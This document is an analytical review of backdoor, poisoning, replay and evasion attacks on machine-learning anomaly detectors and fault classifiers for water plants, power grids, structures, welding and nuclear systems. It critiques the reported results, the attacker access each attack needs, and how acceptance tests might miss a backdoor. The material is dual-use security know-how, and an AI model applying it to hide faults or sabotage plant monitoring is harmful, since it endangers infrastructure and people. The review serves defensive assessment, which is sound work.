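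Recall for B6 and B7 fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83 respectively, so plant operators would still have noticed them. It is unclear why the backdoor had so little effect on these two. Their readings may have been too different from any in the planted rows, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

An attacker confined to one PLC achieved much less. Recall stayed at 0.90 or above for B1, B2, B13 and B14, and rose slightly for B3 and B4. Most of the drop came from attacks that the clean detector already caught poorly.

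Recall per sample also overstates how much the backdoor silenced the detector. The 14 attacks contain 3,596 samples, an average of about 257 each. At a recall of 0.07, the detector would still flag about 18 samples in an attack of average length, and one early alarm might be enough for an operator to investigate. Walita and colleagues did not measure the time until the first alarm, which would show more directly whether a backdoor gives the attacker enough time to do damage.

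### Why the abstracts give different drops

The study has two abstracts with different headline figures. In the version on the website of CISPA, a German centre for security research, Walita and colleagues report that the attack lowered the detector's accuracy by 0.39. The abstract in the paper itself gives a drop of 0.477 in recall. The difference in terms doesn't matter, because accuracy and recall are the same number when every test sample comes from an attack. The difference in size comes from the test data:

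0.58 − 0.19 = 0.39

0.999 − 0.522 = 0.477

The first line shows the best results on the 14 attacks. The second shows the selected-trigger variant's average over repeated training runs, measured on the separate set of 1,000 attack samples.

The detector lost a larger share of its original recall on the 14 attacks (about 67 percent) than on the separate test set (about 48 percent). The absolute drop was larger on the test set because the detector started from almost perfect detection there. The paper's abstract puts the 0.477 drop next to the mean recall of 0.19, although the two come from different tests. Adding them gives a starting recall of 0.667, which the clean detector had on neither test.

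The average of 0.522 is a better guide to what an attacker could expect from one training run, though the figures for the 14 attacks show more clearly how much the result depends on the attack.

### Lower recall without the trigger

The backdoors in this study also weakened the detector when no trigger was present. On the original test data, the selected-trigger variant changed the detector's performance as follows:

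| Measure | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| Precision | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Recall | 0.597 | 0.465 |
| F1 | 0.714 | 0.607 |

Walita and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not dramatically affect performance. That is fair for accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points, but not for recall, because the backdoored detector missed more than half of the anomalous samples. A plant using this detector would be less protected against every kind of anomaly, including ordinary faults unrelated to the attacker.

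Part of the loss may come from how the detector sets its threshold. An earlier paper, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), studies the same type of detector. The paper describes the threshold as the 99.5th percentile of the average reconstruction errors on the training data, so only 0.5 percent of training rows lie above it.

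If 2 percent of the rows carry a trigger that the network reconstructs poorly, those rows can fill the top 0.5 percent of errors and push the threshold up. The detector then also accepts larger errors on data without the trigger. This explanation fits one result from the variant limited to one PLC, where the detector with 2 percent altered data had a threshold more than twice as high as the others.

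### A trigger made of two flow readings

An impossible combination of pump states looks odd to anyone who knows the plant. In a December 2025 conference paper, *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, Kim, Kim and Euom tried to find a more natural-looking trigger. In the SWaT water treatment dataset, they chose two flow readings that normally rise and fall together. In the altered data, one rises as the other falls. They also adjusted a tank level to match the altered inflow and outflow.

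Kim and colleagues' detector combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, which represents the plant as moving between five operating modes that nobody observes directly. The neural network estimates which mode best fits each sample. They altered about 100,000 of 449,919 samples, or 22 percent. They used 80 percent of the altered samples to retrain the detector and kept the rest for testing.

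The attack success rate was 0.685, so the detector classified about two in three samples containing the trigger as normal. Its general performance also fell on every measure.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.969 | 0.882 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.866 |
| Precision | 0.979 | 0.922 |
| F1 | 0.964 | 0.893 |

Kim and colleagues regard this attack as stealthy and effective, but their evidence is weaker than that of the BATADAL study. In the BATADAL tests, the trigger concealed separate attacks, such as a tank overflow. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the broken relation between the flows was both the trigger and the anomaly. Their success rate shows that the detector learned to accept that broken relation, but it does not show whether the trigger would also conceal an unrelated attack. They also do not report how many of the same samples the clean detector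 accepted, so some might have escaped detection without the backdoor.

Under the usual definitions, the share of positive samples in a test set can be calculated from accuracy, recall and precision. The reported figures imply a share of about 44 percent before the attack and about 57 percent after it, so the two detectors seem to have been tested on different mixes of data. This difference, rather than the backdoor, could explain some of the fall in accuracy.

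A success rate of 0.685 may also be too low to hide a long attack. If the detector flagged each triggered sample independently with a probability of 0.315, and an alarm required three flagged samples in a row, the alarm would sound after about 45 samples on average. That is less than a minute at SWaT's rate of one reading per second. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and if they clustered in certain operating states, an attacker who knew which states these were could avoid them.

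Kim and colleagues also warn that backdoors could cause many false alarms, which would raise operating costs, delay the response to real anomalies and possibly lead to physical harm. The warning is plausible, but they did not test it. Their experiment measured only whether the detector failed to raise an alarm.

### Would an acceptance test notice?

A plant can test a new or retrained detector before relying on it, but whether the test would reveal these backdoors depends mostly on what the engineers compare the result with.

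If the plant has an earlier version of the same detector, a fall in accuracy from 0.969 to 0.882, with the miss rate rising from 5 to about 13 percent, should be obvious. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a change of that size. In the SWaT experiments of Ozbek and colleagues, F1 for most clean detectors varied by less than 0.01 between runs. F1 fell by about 0.07 in the study by Kim and colleagues and by about 0.11 in the BATADAL study. The variation between runs will differ by dataset and detector, but both drops are large enough that engineers should look for a cause.

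A plant buying its first detector has no earlier score for comparison, so the backdoored detector's F1 score of 0.893 would look good. It is slightly higher than the best clean score among the 11 detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested on SWaT, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different test methods. The plant would therefore learn little from a single score. Training a second detector on the same data wouldn't necessarily help, since it could learn the same backdoor.

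The test also needs recorded attacks, which most plants lack. With normal data alone, engineers can measure false alarms but not recall. The selected-trigger backdoor in the BATADAL study lowered the detector's recall but left its precision almost unchanged, so a test for false alarms alone would probably have missed it. Kim and colleagues' detector might have failed a false-alarm test. If "positive" in their results means anomalous, the figures imply that the share of normal samples it flagged rose from about 1.6 to 9.6 percent.

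Overall scores can hide damage even when recorded attacks are available. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on SWaT data divided among ten simulated sites. Three malicious sites added recordings of chosen attacks to their supposedly normal data. With plain averaging of the sites' updates, the shared detector's recall on the chosen attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points over 20 runs, but its overall F1 score did not fall. Most of the test data came from normal operation, and the damage affected only a few attacks.

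Nijsse and colleagues therefore measure recall separately for the attacks that the poisoning is meant to hide. Plant operators could do the same for each kind of attack they have on record. This would help detect poisoning without a trigger, because the detector misses the chosen attack every time. It would help less with a backdoor, whose full effect appears only if the test data contains the trigger.

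### Replaying old readings

An attacker who can present a trigger already has some access to the detector's live data. The simplest alternative is to use that access to replay old readings from normal operation.

Erba and colleagues tested replay on BATADAL, with a detector whose clean recall was 0.60, almost the same as in the backdoor study. When they replayed all 43 readings, recall fell to zero. Replay hid anomalies better than any of the backdoors did, and it required no access to the training data and no knowledge of the detector.

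Replay fails when the attacker controls only some of the readings. With 25 of the 43 readings replayed, the detector's recall rose to 0.94 because the old readings conflicted with the current ones. Erba and colleagues found that an attacker needed control of about 95 percent of the readings for replay to work.

The selected trigger occupied the 12 reported pump and valve states among the 43 values and left the sensor readings unchanged, yet it reduced mean recall to 0.19. An attacker who can change those states but not the sensor readings would get more from a backdoor than from replay. It is unclear how often an attacker would have only that access. The states come from several PLCs, so the attacker probably needs access at a point where their data comes together, such as the connection between SCADA and the detector. An attacker with access there can often change the sensor readings as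 well.

The backdoor seems to lose its advantage over replay when the attacker controls only one PLC. Replaying one PLC's readings reduced recall to 0.36 in tests by Erba and colleagues, whereas the backdoor limited to one PLC left it at 0.52. The comparison is rough because the replay attacker could change all the readings from that PLC, while the backdoor used only three or four pump or valve states, and the two studies may have used different PLCs.

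If the attacker changed the data between SCADA and the detector, operators would still see the true tank level on their screens, and a fixed high-level alarm in SCADA would still work. To hide an overflow from the operators too, the attacker would have to falsify the readings before they reach SCADA. The trigger's false pump states would then also appear on the operators' screens.

### Computing false readings during the attack

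Evasion requires computation during the attack, which Walita and colleagues see as a disadvantage compared with the backdoor. They timed their best backdoor variant against two evasion methods by Erba and colleagues and the targeted poisoning method of Kravchik and colleagues. The last column below shows their timings applied to the 3,596 attack samples in BATADAL.

| Method | Preparation | Time per altered sample | Total for 3,596 samples |
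|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with selected trigger | 129 s | None | About 2 minutes |
| Targeted poisoning | 300 s | None | About 5 minutes |
| Evasion by step-by-step search | None | 2.28 s | About 2.3 hours |
| Evasion with a trained network | 14 s | 0.002 s | About 22 seconds |

The backdoor is faster than poisoning and much faster than the step-by-step search. Evasion with a trained network takes even less computing time, and the backdoor would become faster overall only after about 57,000 altered samples. Even the slow search easily keeps up with the BATADAL data of Erba and colleagues, which has one reading every 15 minutes, so computing time is a weak argument for the backdoor, at least in a water network. Getting access to the training data and to the detector's live data would take an intruder far longer than any of these computations.

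Evasion concealed attacks about as well as backdoors did. The trained network reduced recall to 0.14 when it could change all 43 readings, and to 0.35 when it could change ten. The step-by-step search, which requires full knowledge of the detector, reduced it to 0.22 with ten. Erba and colleagues also tried both methods in real time on WADI, a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore. The detector there caught four of five unconcealed process manipulations, but none when either method could change all the readings. The backdoor studies used only recorded data, so there is no comparable evidence that a backdoor would work on a running process.

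### Poisoning for one known attack

The attacker's remaining option is to poison the detector so that it accepts one planned attack. Walita and colleagues argue that this doesn't reliably hide other attacks, and they tested the claim by repeating Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning experiments. They could not get comparable results on BATADAL, so they used the original SWaT setup with its seven artificial attacks.

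They poisoned a detector to hide each of the seven attacks in turn and tested it on the other six, which gave 42 combinations. In 26 of them, the poisoning also hid the other attack. In the remaining 16, the detector caught the other attack completely. Three of the attacks raised a tank's reported level above its high limit, and poisoning for any one of these hid all six others. Poisoning for attacks with slowly rising or very low levels hid other attacks less often.

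These results support a weaker claim than the one Walita and colleagues make. Targeted poisoning transferred in about 62 percent of cases, and an attacker who chose the right attack to poison for could hide all seven. But all seven involved water levels, so the test doesn't show whether poisoning for a level attack would also hide a manipulated pump or a false pressure reading. The backdoor did not transfer to everything either, as B6 and B7 show. The two methods were tested on different datasets and kinds of attack, so it is uncertain which generalises better.

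Poisoning has a practical advantage because once the detector has learned to accept the planned attack, the attacker doesn't need to change its live data separately to present a trigger. The effect can be modest, however. In the experiment by Nijsse and colleagues, the poisoned sites reduced recall by 11.7 points, compared with 39 points for the best backdoor on BATADAL, although the attackers in the poisoning experiment controlled only three of ten sites. An intruder with one planned attack and no lasting access to the detector's live data would probably still choose poisoning.

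## Hiding faults in power grids and structures

The detector that Walita and colleagues attacked learned only from data on normal operation, but many models for power grids and structures learn from labelled examples of faults, which makes a backdoor simpler to plant. A fault classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as "normal", "voltage too low" or "fault in zone 2", so the attacker only has to link the trigger to one of them.

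An attacker can hide faults by adding the trigger to fault samples in the training data and relabeling them as normal, but anyone who compares the labels with the readings can spot the contradiction. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that are already normal, so every label stays correct. The model can still learn to treat the trigger as a sign of normal operation.

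Other models produce a number or a curve instead of a class, and a backdoor in them does a different kind of harm.

| Output of the model | What the trigger changes | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | A fault becomes "normal", or the reverse | A missed or false fault |
| Location of a fault | One zone becomes another | Repair crews go to the wrong place |
| Size of a defect | A serious defect becomes negligible | Nobody repairs it |
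| Forecast of solar and wind output | A realistic curve becomes a misleading one | Poor schedules for storage, charging and power purchases |

### Missed faults on a simulated grid

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (May 2026), Jean and Kuniyilh used the IEEE 123-bus test feeder, a standard computer model of a 4.16-kilovolt distribution network. They simulated normal operation, as well as overvoltages and voltage drops at every bus, which is a point where lines, loads or equipment connect. Utilities keep the voltage in such a network within about 5 percent of its nominal value by adjusting capacitor banks, transformers and solar inverters. An intruder who manipulates that equipment can push the voltage out of range.

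The detector converts a snapshot of the grid, and each of several short text descriptions of possible grid states, into a list of numbers. It then picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the snapshot's.

One attack plants a clean-label backdoor with the help of a second neural network, which learns to make small changes to grid data. The attacker can alter training data and gets feedback on the detector's errors during training. At run time, the attacker must still control some of the grid's nodes to change their data before it reaches the detector.

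Without the trigger, the backdoored detector was almost as good as the clean one, with an accuracy of 0.84 instead of 0.87 and an F1 score of 0.84 instead of 0.88. These are averages over several target classes and over training sets with 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data altered. On a test set of 1,000 samples, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap of 0.03 about one time in 20, so an acceptance test could easily miss the difference.

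The trigger lowered the F1 score for the fault classes, and the drop grew as the altered share increased. Jean and Kuniyilh tested shares of up to 40 percent and consider the attack successful at 10 percent. They chart the F1 scores but give no attack success rate, so it is hard to say how many faults an operator would miss.

The steady F1 score of the "no fault" class, which they also cite, is weak evidence of stealth. If they had scored the hidden faults together with normal data, each fault labelled "no fault" would have lowered that class's precision, and so its F1 score. The steady score suggests that they scored the two separately.

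Jean and Kuniyilh name three kinds of harm, but they tested them unequally.

| Harm | What the detector reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | A fault is normal operation | Tested, with lower F1 scores for the fault classes |
| False fault | Normal operation is a fault | Fault classes also served as targets, but there is no separate result |
| Wrong location | A fault is somewhere else | Defined but no result |

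Most of their tests used only two classes, fault and no fault, which cannot show whether the detector would name the wrong bus.

A classifier with more classes can also learn a backdoor, and the reported success rate is much higher. In *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning based Power Quality Disturbances Classification*, Khan, Nabil and colleagues (2025) used 255,000 short voltage waveforms in 17 classes, including normal operation, voltage sags and interruptions. They altered 20 percent of the training data and hid the trigger in the signal's frequency content, where it barely changes the visible shape of the waveform. The trigger produced the class they wanted in 99.9 percent of cases, averaged over several types of neural network.

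Khan and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider at the equipment manufacturer or the utility, who is present when engineers train the model and later has access to an unattended substation. They acknowledge that such a person could simply shut equipment down, but argue that a backdoor lets the insider do lasting damage without losing the job. Their dataset contains equal numbers of examples from all 17 classes, whereas a real grid operates normally most of the time, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the model would raise false alarms in service.

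### Sending repair crews to the wrong place

In a wrong-location attack, the detector raises an alarm but reports the wrong place, so the crew searches a healthy section of line while the real fault remains. Operators who check only whether the detector raises alarms would find nothing wrong.

The available measurements come from evasion attacks. In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023) simulated short circuits in four zones of a 13-bus feeder, varying the fault type and resistance to produce 3,872 samples. Before any attack, their neural network identified the correct zone in 71 percent of cases, so a crew relying on it would already have gone to the wrong zone for nearly three in ten faults.

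They then computed small changes to the network's inputs, using full knowledge of the model. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 16 percent when the attacker would accept any wrong zone, and to about 27 percent when the attacker wanted a particular one. Random guessing among four zones would give 25 percent. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy far less.

Ardito and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which a crew goes to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2. They report only how often the network was wrong, not how often it named the zone the attacker had chosen. Neither they nor Jean and Kuniyilh measured how well a backdoor could redirect a crew.

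### An object on a metal plate

All the attacks so far require someone to alter data on its way to the model. If the trigger is instead a physical object that the sensors pick up, the attacker doesn't need to access the data network at run time. The sensor readings are real, so encryption, message authentication and comparisons between copies of the data reveal nothing unusual.

CEA-List's *SHM*, a June 2026 announcement from the French research institute, describes a backdoor attack on structural health monitoring (SHM), the use of permanent sensors to find damage in bridges, rails or industrial equipment. The researchers attached piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibrations into electrical signals, to a metal plate. A neural network used the signals to estimate the position and size of defects. After the researchers planted a backdoor in the network, an object on the plate made the network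 miss a real defect in more than 80 percent of physical trials. A purely digital trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time.

The slides of a September 2025 workshop talk, *Deceiving Defect Detection*, explain the design. The training data consisted of 1,810 simulated samples and 272 from experiments, each labelled with the defect's position (*x*, *y*) and radius *r*. Training minimised

*L* = *L*(position) + *β* *L*(radius)

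where the two terms are squared errors and *β* sets how much the radius counts. The researchers added a poisoned copy of each sample, with the trigger present, the position unchanged and the radius set to zero. They counted the attack as successful if the network then estimated a radius below 1 millimetre, the size below which nobody would need to intervene.

In the slides, the digital attacks succeeded in 85.7 to 98.2 percent of cases, depending on the trigger, but the physical attack succeeded in only 51.8 percent. Unlike a digital trigger, which changes only the data, a real object used as a trigger also changes the vibrations that reveal the defect. The physical attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, but failed when one hid the other.

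Position therefore limits what the attacker can do. A saboteur who damages a structure can place the object to suit the defect, but someone who wants to hide natural cracks cannot know where they will appear. The slides suggest that good positioning would give a high success rate, which may partly explain why the rate had risen to over 80 percent by June 2026. The researchers also planned to change how training balances normal accuracy against the backdoor.

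The physical backdoor made the network somewhat less accurate even when the trigger was absent. The average error on the radius rose from 1.51 millimetres in the clean network to as much as 2.06 in the backdoored versions. According to the slides, this is a slight degradation, but the largest increase is more than a third. The clean network's average error already exceeded the 1-millimetre limit, so it could have missed some small defects without any attack.

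The attacker also needs a lot of access beforehand. Half of the training samples were poisoned copies, and the researchers also changed the training objective to make the physical trigger work. The attacker would therefore probably be a vendor or an insider who runs the training. Someone must then place the object on the structure and leave it there, where an inspector might see it. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the network correctly detected defects again after the team retrained it as a defence.

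### A spot of light on a weld

Light could also serve as a physical trigger. Huo, Schmies and colleagues' *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems in Laser Beam Welding* studies an attack on a neural network that monitors video of a weld and raises an alarm when a crack forms. The researchers produced real cracks by pulling steel sheets apart during welding, but simulated the light by digitally adding a bright spot to the recorded images.

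The network missed up to about 95 percent of crack images containing the spot and stayed about 99 percent accurate on ordinary images. When the spot was in a corner instead of the centre, the attack's success rate fell to between 46 and 86 percent. The researchers had to alter about 2 percent of the training images when they used false labels, but about 40 percent in the clean-label version, where the labels stayed correct.

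Huo and colleagues measured how long the backdoor delayed the first warning, which the water experiments did not measure. On clean data, the two backdoored networks gave their first warnings at images 1,532 and 1,521. With the trigger, they gave them at images 1,654 and 1,653. At 778 images per second, the delays were about 0.16 and 0.17 seconds. The laser moved at one metre per minute, so it welded less than 3 millimetres during either delay.

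That would make little difference to an inspector who rejects the whole piece after any warning. But a controller meant to adjust the laser as soon as a crack starts would react too late, because a crack was visible for only about 200 images in total.

### Forecasts that lead to bad schedules

Grid operators plan the next day from forecasts, so an attacker can cause problems by changing a forecast, without hiding a fault. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast solar and wind output. The models use one to seven days of past data to predict the next day in 15-minute steps. When the trigger appears in the past data, the forecast changes to a curve that the attacker chose in advance.

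An optimisation program then uses the forecast to schedule equipment on the grid. Chen and colleagues applied each schedule to the true solar and wind output and compared the result with the best possible schedule under perfect knowledge. They did this for three planning tasks on four simulated distribution networks of 13 to 123 buses, with 200 scenarios for each combination. The table shows averages over the four networks.

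| Planning task | Gap to best schedule, clean forecast | Gap, backdoored forecast | Voltage violations, clean | Voltage violations, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus electric-car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The 87.3 percent figure refers to the quantity minimised in the voltage task, which combines energy losses with penalties for voltages outside the permitted range, so it is not a rise in the utility's bills. In the dispatch task, the backdoored forecast made operation about 17 percent more expensive than a clean forecast did. Voltage violations became several times more common but remained below 1 percent on average.

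In a case study on the 33-bus network, the extra cost arose because the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The scheduling program left the transformer and capacitor settings unchanged but did not charge the batteries enough beforehand. The operator then had to buy power when prices were highest and reduce or interrupt electric-car charging in the evening.

Chen and colleagues also considered a utility that cannot reduce car charging at short notice, and the program found no schedule that met all the constraints. They describe this as a severe security failure, but the result does not show that a blackout would follow. The outcome would depend on protective equipment and on the utility's options for cutting demand.

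The size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Chen and colleagues chose the time of day and the shape of the false curve based on how they would affect the schedule. Their attack caused larger losses than an earlier backdoor method, even though its forecasts deviated less from the target curve. A utility that tracks only average forecast error could therefore underestimate the problem. Without the trigger, the average absolute error on the 33-bus network rose only from 0.163 to 0.172.

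In the researchers' checks, two earlier backdoor methods sometimes produced physically impossible data, such as solar power at night or wind power that did not match the wind speed. The new method produced almost no obvious violations. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data failed to recognise the poisoned data, with AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505, about the same as guessing.

That result is less surprising given that the attack's training already penalised impossible or jagged values. A check for solar power at night is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, though it cannot detect a sunny forecast for a day that turns out cloudy.

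### Nuclear prototypes and proposals

Similar research on nuclear plants offers less evidence about backdoors. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes prototypes from Idaho National Laboratory and two universities. Undergraduate students did most of the technical work. One prototype used data from a reactor simulator and a model that classified the data as steady operation or a transient (a temporary departure from steady operation). The trigger could make the model label a transient as steady operation or the reverse, while accuracy on unaltered data stayed high.

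The first versions of the attack worked in only about three-quarters of runs in one direction and half in the other, until the students corrected an error in their program. The laboratory's later success rate of 100 percent comes from two sets of runs, one of 12 and one of 6, on a simple two-class problem. Spirito and colleagues suggest testing models that distinguish several kinds of transient, where a wrong answer could lead operators to respond to the wrong event.

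*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) examines software that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute is developing. The software diagnoses abnormal conditions, predicts how long operators have before the reactor shuts down, and recommends procedures. A wrong diagnosis could also affect the recommendation. Chae and colleagues worry most about a wrong diagnosis that the software presents with high confidence.

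They proposed backdoor tests in which the poisoned model would have to pass the supplier's normal verification. They reported no attack results, although their conclusion says the study highlighted that causing misdiagnosis is feasible. Their only experiment showed which plant readings most influenced the diagnosis in three kinds of accident. That helps operators decide which data to protect first, but it does not show that a backdoor would work.

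The Korean software also checks incoming signals and tries to reconstruct any that differ from its training data. This might remove a trigger before it reaches the diagnosis model. But if the checking model was trained on the same poisoned data, it might not flag the trigger. The system was still a prototype in May 2026, when *Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Jang and Koo, 2026) presented further plans for testing it.

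### From simulation to a working plant

The studies differ in how much of the attack took place outside a computer.

| Study | Source of the process data | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Jean and Kuniyilh | Simulated grid | Added to the data |
| Chen and colleagues | Renewable-energy dataset and simulated grids | Added to the data |
| Spirito and colleagues | Reactor simulator | Added to the data |
| Huo and colleagues | Real welds in a laboratory | Light spot added to the images |
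| CEA-List | Simulation and a real metal plate | Real object on the plate |

Only CEA-List compared digital and physical versions of the same attack. In September 2025, the physical version succeeded at least 34 percentage points less often than the digital one, but nine months later both had high success rates. An attack that first performs poorly on real equipment may therefore still become practical.

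A bridge or pipeline may differ just as much from a laboratory plate. Temperature, traffic and corrosion all affect vibrations and could weaken the trigger. They could also make the clean network less reliable, so an attacker would have less need to hide faults from it.

In power grid studies, results varied with the size of the test network, but not in a consistent direction. *Vulnerability of data driven transient stability prediction* tested 18 types of model on networks of 39 and 179 buses, using false data at run time instead of backdoors. Some models that did well on clean data became much worse on the larger network, so tests on small networks may make models look safer than they are. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the harm was smaller on the largest network. For the task that included car charging, the gap to the best schedule was 40.3 percent with 33 buses and 19.6 percent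 with 123. The networks also had different amounts of solar power and storage, so size may not be the cause.

The simulation also fixed the charging plan and the main switching decisions a day ahead. A utility that updates its forecasts and schedules during the day could correct some of the damage, unless the trigger was still present in the newer data.

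## Raising false alarms and what they cost

Whether an attacker can plant a false-alarm backdoor through the training data alone depends on how the detector learns.

### Planting a false alarm

To make a fault classifier raise false alarms, an attacker reverses the methods for hiding a fault. They add the trigger to normal training samples and relabel them as faults or, in a clean-label attack, add it to training samples that already show faults.

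A detector trained only on normal data has no fault label for an attacker to misuse. Adding normal readings that contain the trigger to the training data only makes an alarm less likely, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the readings it trains on. Adding readings from real attacks makes the detector accept more attacks, as Ozbek and colleagues found in their contamination tests.

To raise false alarms, the attacker needs the autoencoder to reconstruct triggered readings badly. An extra row of training data cannot teach it to do this, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input and there is no separate label to falsify. Someone who runs the training could change its objective to reward large errors when the trigger is present, and someone with access to the finished model could alter its weights.

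Research on images supports this reasoning. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) attacked classifiers that treat an image as an outlier when they are not confident about its class. They wanted a trigger that would make ordinary images look like outliers. They report that adding ordinary images with the trigger to the training data instead made the classifier more confident about them. They then added each image several times, once under every possible label, so that the classifier learned to be unsure when the trigger appeared.

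That solution needs class labels, which an autoencoder doesn't use. On street scenes, the AUC fell from 0.841 without triggers to 0.023 with them, so the classifier nearly always ranked outliers as more normal than ordinary images. But this test also used triggers that hide outliers, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the triggers meant to raise them would cause on their own.

Detectors that forecast are probably an exception. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector, trained only on normal data, that predicts the plant's next state from recent readings and compares the prediction with what happens. Its training data does contain a separate answer for each input, which is the readings that follow. *BACKTIME* (2024) describes how an attacker can exploit this in forecasting models by changing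 the training data so that a chosen pattern follows the trigger. The model then predicts that pattern whenever it receives the trigger.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, calculated how far such an attack moves the forecast. For an ideal model that minimises squared error,

*f*(*X*, trigger) − E[*Y*₀ | *X*, trigger] = E[Δ | *X*, trigger]

*f* is the forecast, *X* is the recent readings, *Y*₀ is the readings that would naturally have followed, and Δ is the attacker's change to *Y*₀ in the training data. The forecast therefore shifts by the average change the attacker made.

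In a forecasting detector, this shift would appear as a residual. Suppose the altered records show the tank level 0.25 higher after each trigger than it really was. When the trigger appears in the live data, the detector predicts 0.80 but the tank stays at 0.55, so the residual is 0.25, which exceeds the threshold of 0.10.

Obioma and colleagues tested four published attacks on traffic, weather and electricity data. The difference between an attack's success with its trigger and without it reached 0.998 in the strongest case and averaged 0.644 for *BACKTIME*. They did not test anomaly detectors, so it is only an inference that the same method would cause false alarms. It might work less well on the detector Jia and colleagues describe, which adds up prediction errors over time, because one wrong forecast might not be enough to raise an alarm.

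An insider could also cause false alarms by removing data from the training archive. If the archive has no record of the plant switching to its emergency supply, a detector trained only on normal data will probably flag the switch when it happens. The emergency then acts as the trigger, and the alarm comes when operators are busiest. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an honest engineer could easily leave out the same data by mistake.

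### What a backdoor adds

An attacker who can change live readings can cause false alarms without a backdoor. For example, reporting a tank level of 0.90 instead of 0.55 can set off a clean detector. Jia and colleagues note that small changes can also widen the gap between predicted and actual readings, which would lower confidence in the detector. Even a failed attempt to hide an attack can cause extra alarms, as Erba and colleagues' partial replays did.

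A backdoor makes the cause of a false alarm harder to find. If an attacker falsifies a tank level reading, a technician can compare it with a gauge on the tank and then check the sensor and its connection. If the trigger is an unusual but plausible combination of readings, each reading may pass that check. When the trigger is a real operating state, all the readings are true, so comparing them with gauges won't reveal the cause.

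If the trigger can occur naturally, such as a rare pump configuration, it can set off false alarms even after the attacker has lost access. An attacker who still has access could set off a false alarm while attacking another part of the plant, when staff have little time for a second investigation.

After several alarms with no visible cause, engineers may correctly conclude that the model is faulty but not suspect sabotage. If they raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 to stop the false alarms in the tank example, the detector will also miss a real overfill to 0.80, whose residual is 0.25. The attacker has then weakened the detector for every later anomaly, with or without a trigger.

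But false alarms also leave evidence. Each one has a time and a set of readings that an investigator can compare with the others, whereas a backdoor that suppresses alarms leaves no alarms to examine. Retraining may also remove the backdoor, because an autoencoder learns to accept the triggered readings if engineers add them to its training data as examples of normal operation.

A backdoor is hardly worth the effort for an intruder who can already change readings and only wants to be a nuisance. It makes more sense for a vendor's employee or a plant insider who wants to discredit the detector and will lose access later.

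### The experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have measured a false-alarm backdoor in an industrial detector trained only on normal data. Walita and colleagues tested only backdoors that conceal anomalies, and Kim and colleagues warned of false alarms but did not measure them. In Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning research, false alarms on normal data were a side effect the attacker had to avoid.

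Research on other kinds of data also emphasizes missed anomalies. *BadSAD* (2024), which studies an image anomaly detector, assumes an attacker who has complete control of training and could presumably cause false alarms too, but its attack aims only to make abnormal images look normal. Jia and colleagues justify this preference on the grounds that a missed attack on a physical plant can have serious consequences.

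The closest industrial result comes from Idaho National Laboratory's two-label reactor classifier, whose backdoor could also cause false alarms. The researchers did not study how often an operator would receive such alarms or what they would cost.

### How many alarms would be real

Most alarms are false when real anomalies are rare, even if the detector is good. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this for computer networks using Bayes' theorem. In the terms of an anomaly detector, the probability that an alarm is real is

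P(anomaly | alarm) = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of time that is anomalous and *f* is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a plant has one anomalous hour in a year of 8,760 hours. Its detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent per hour. On average it produces 0.9 true alarms and 87.6 false ones a year, so about 1 percent of its alarms are real. The table adds alarms from a backdoor to these.

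| Triggered alarms | All false alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 1.0% |
| One a day | 453 | 0.20% |
| Ten a day | 3,738 | 0.024% |

If the backdoor causes ten false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 4,150 is real. The detector's recall is still 0.9, so testing it on recorded attacks would not reveal the problem.

Without a backdoor, half the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.01 percent per hour, or roughly one false alarm every 13 months. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the system caught every intrusion, one false alarm per 100,000 normal records would make a third of all alarms false.

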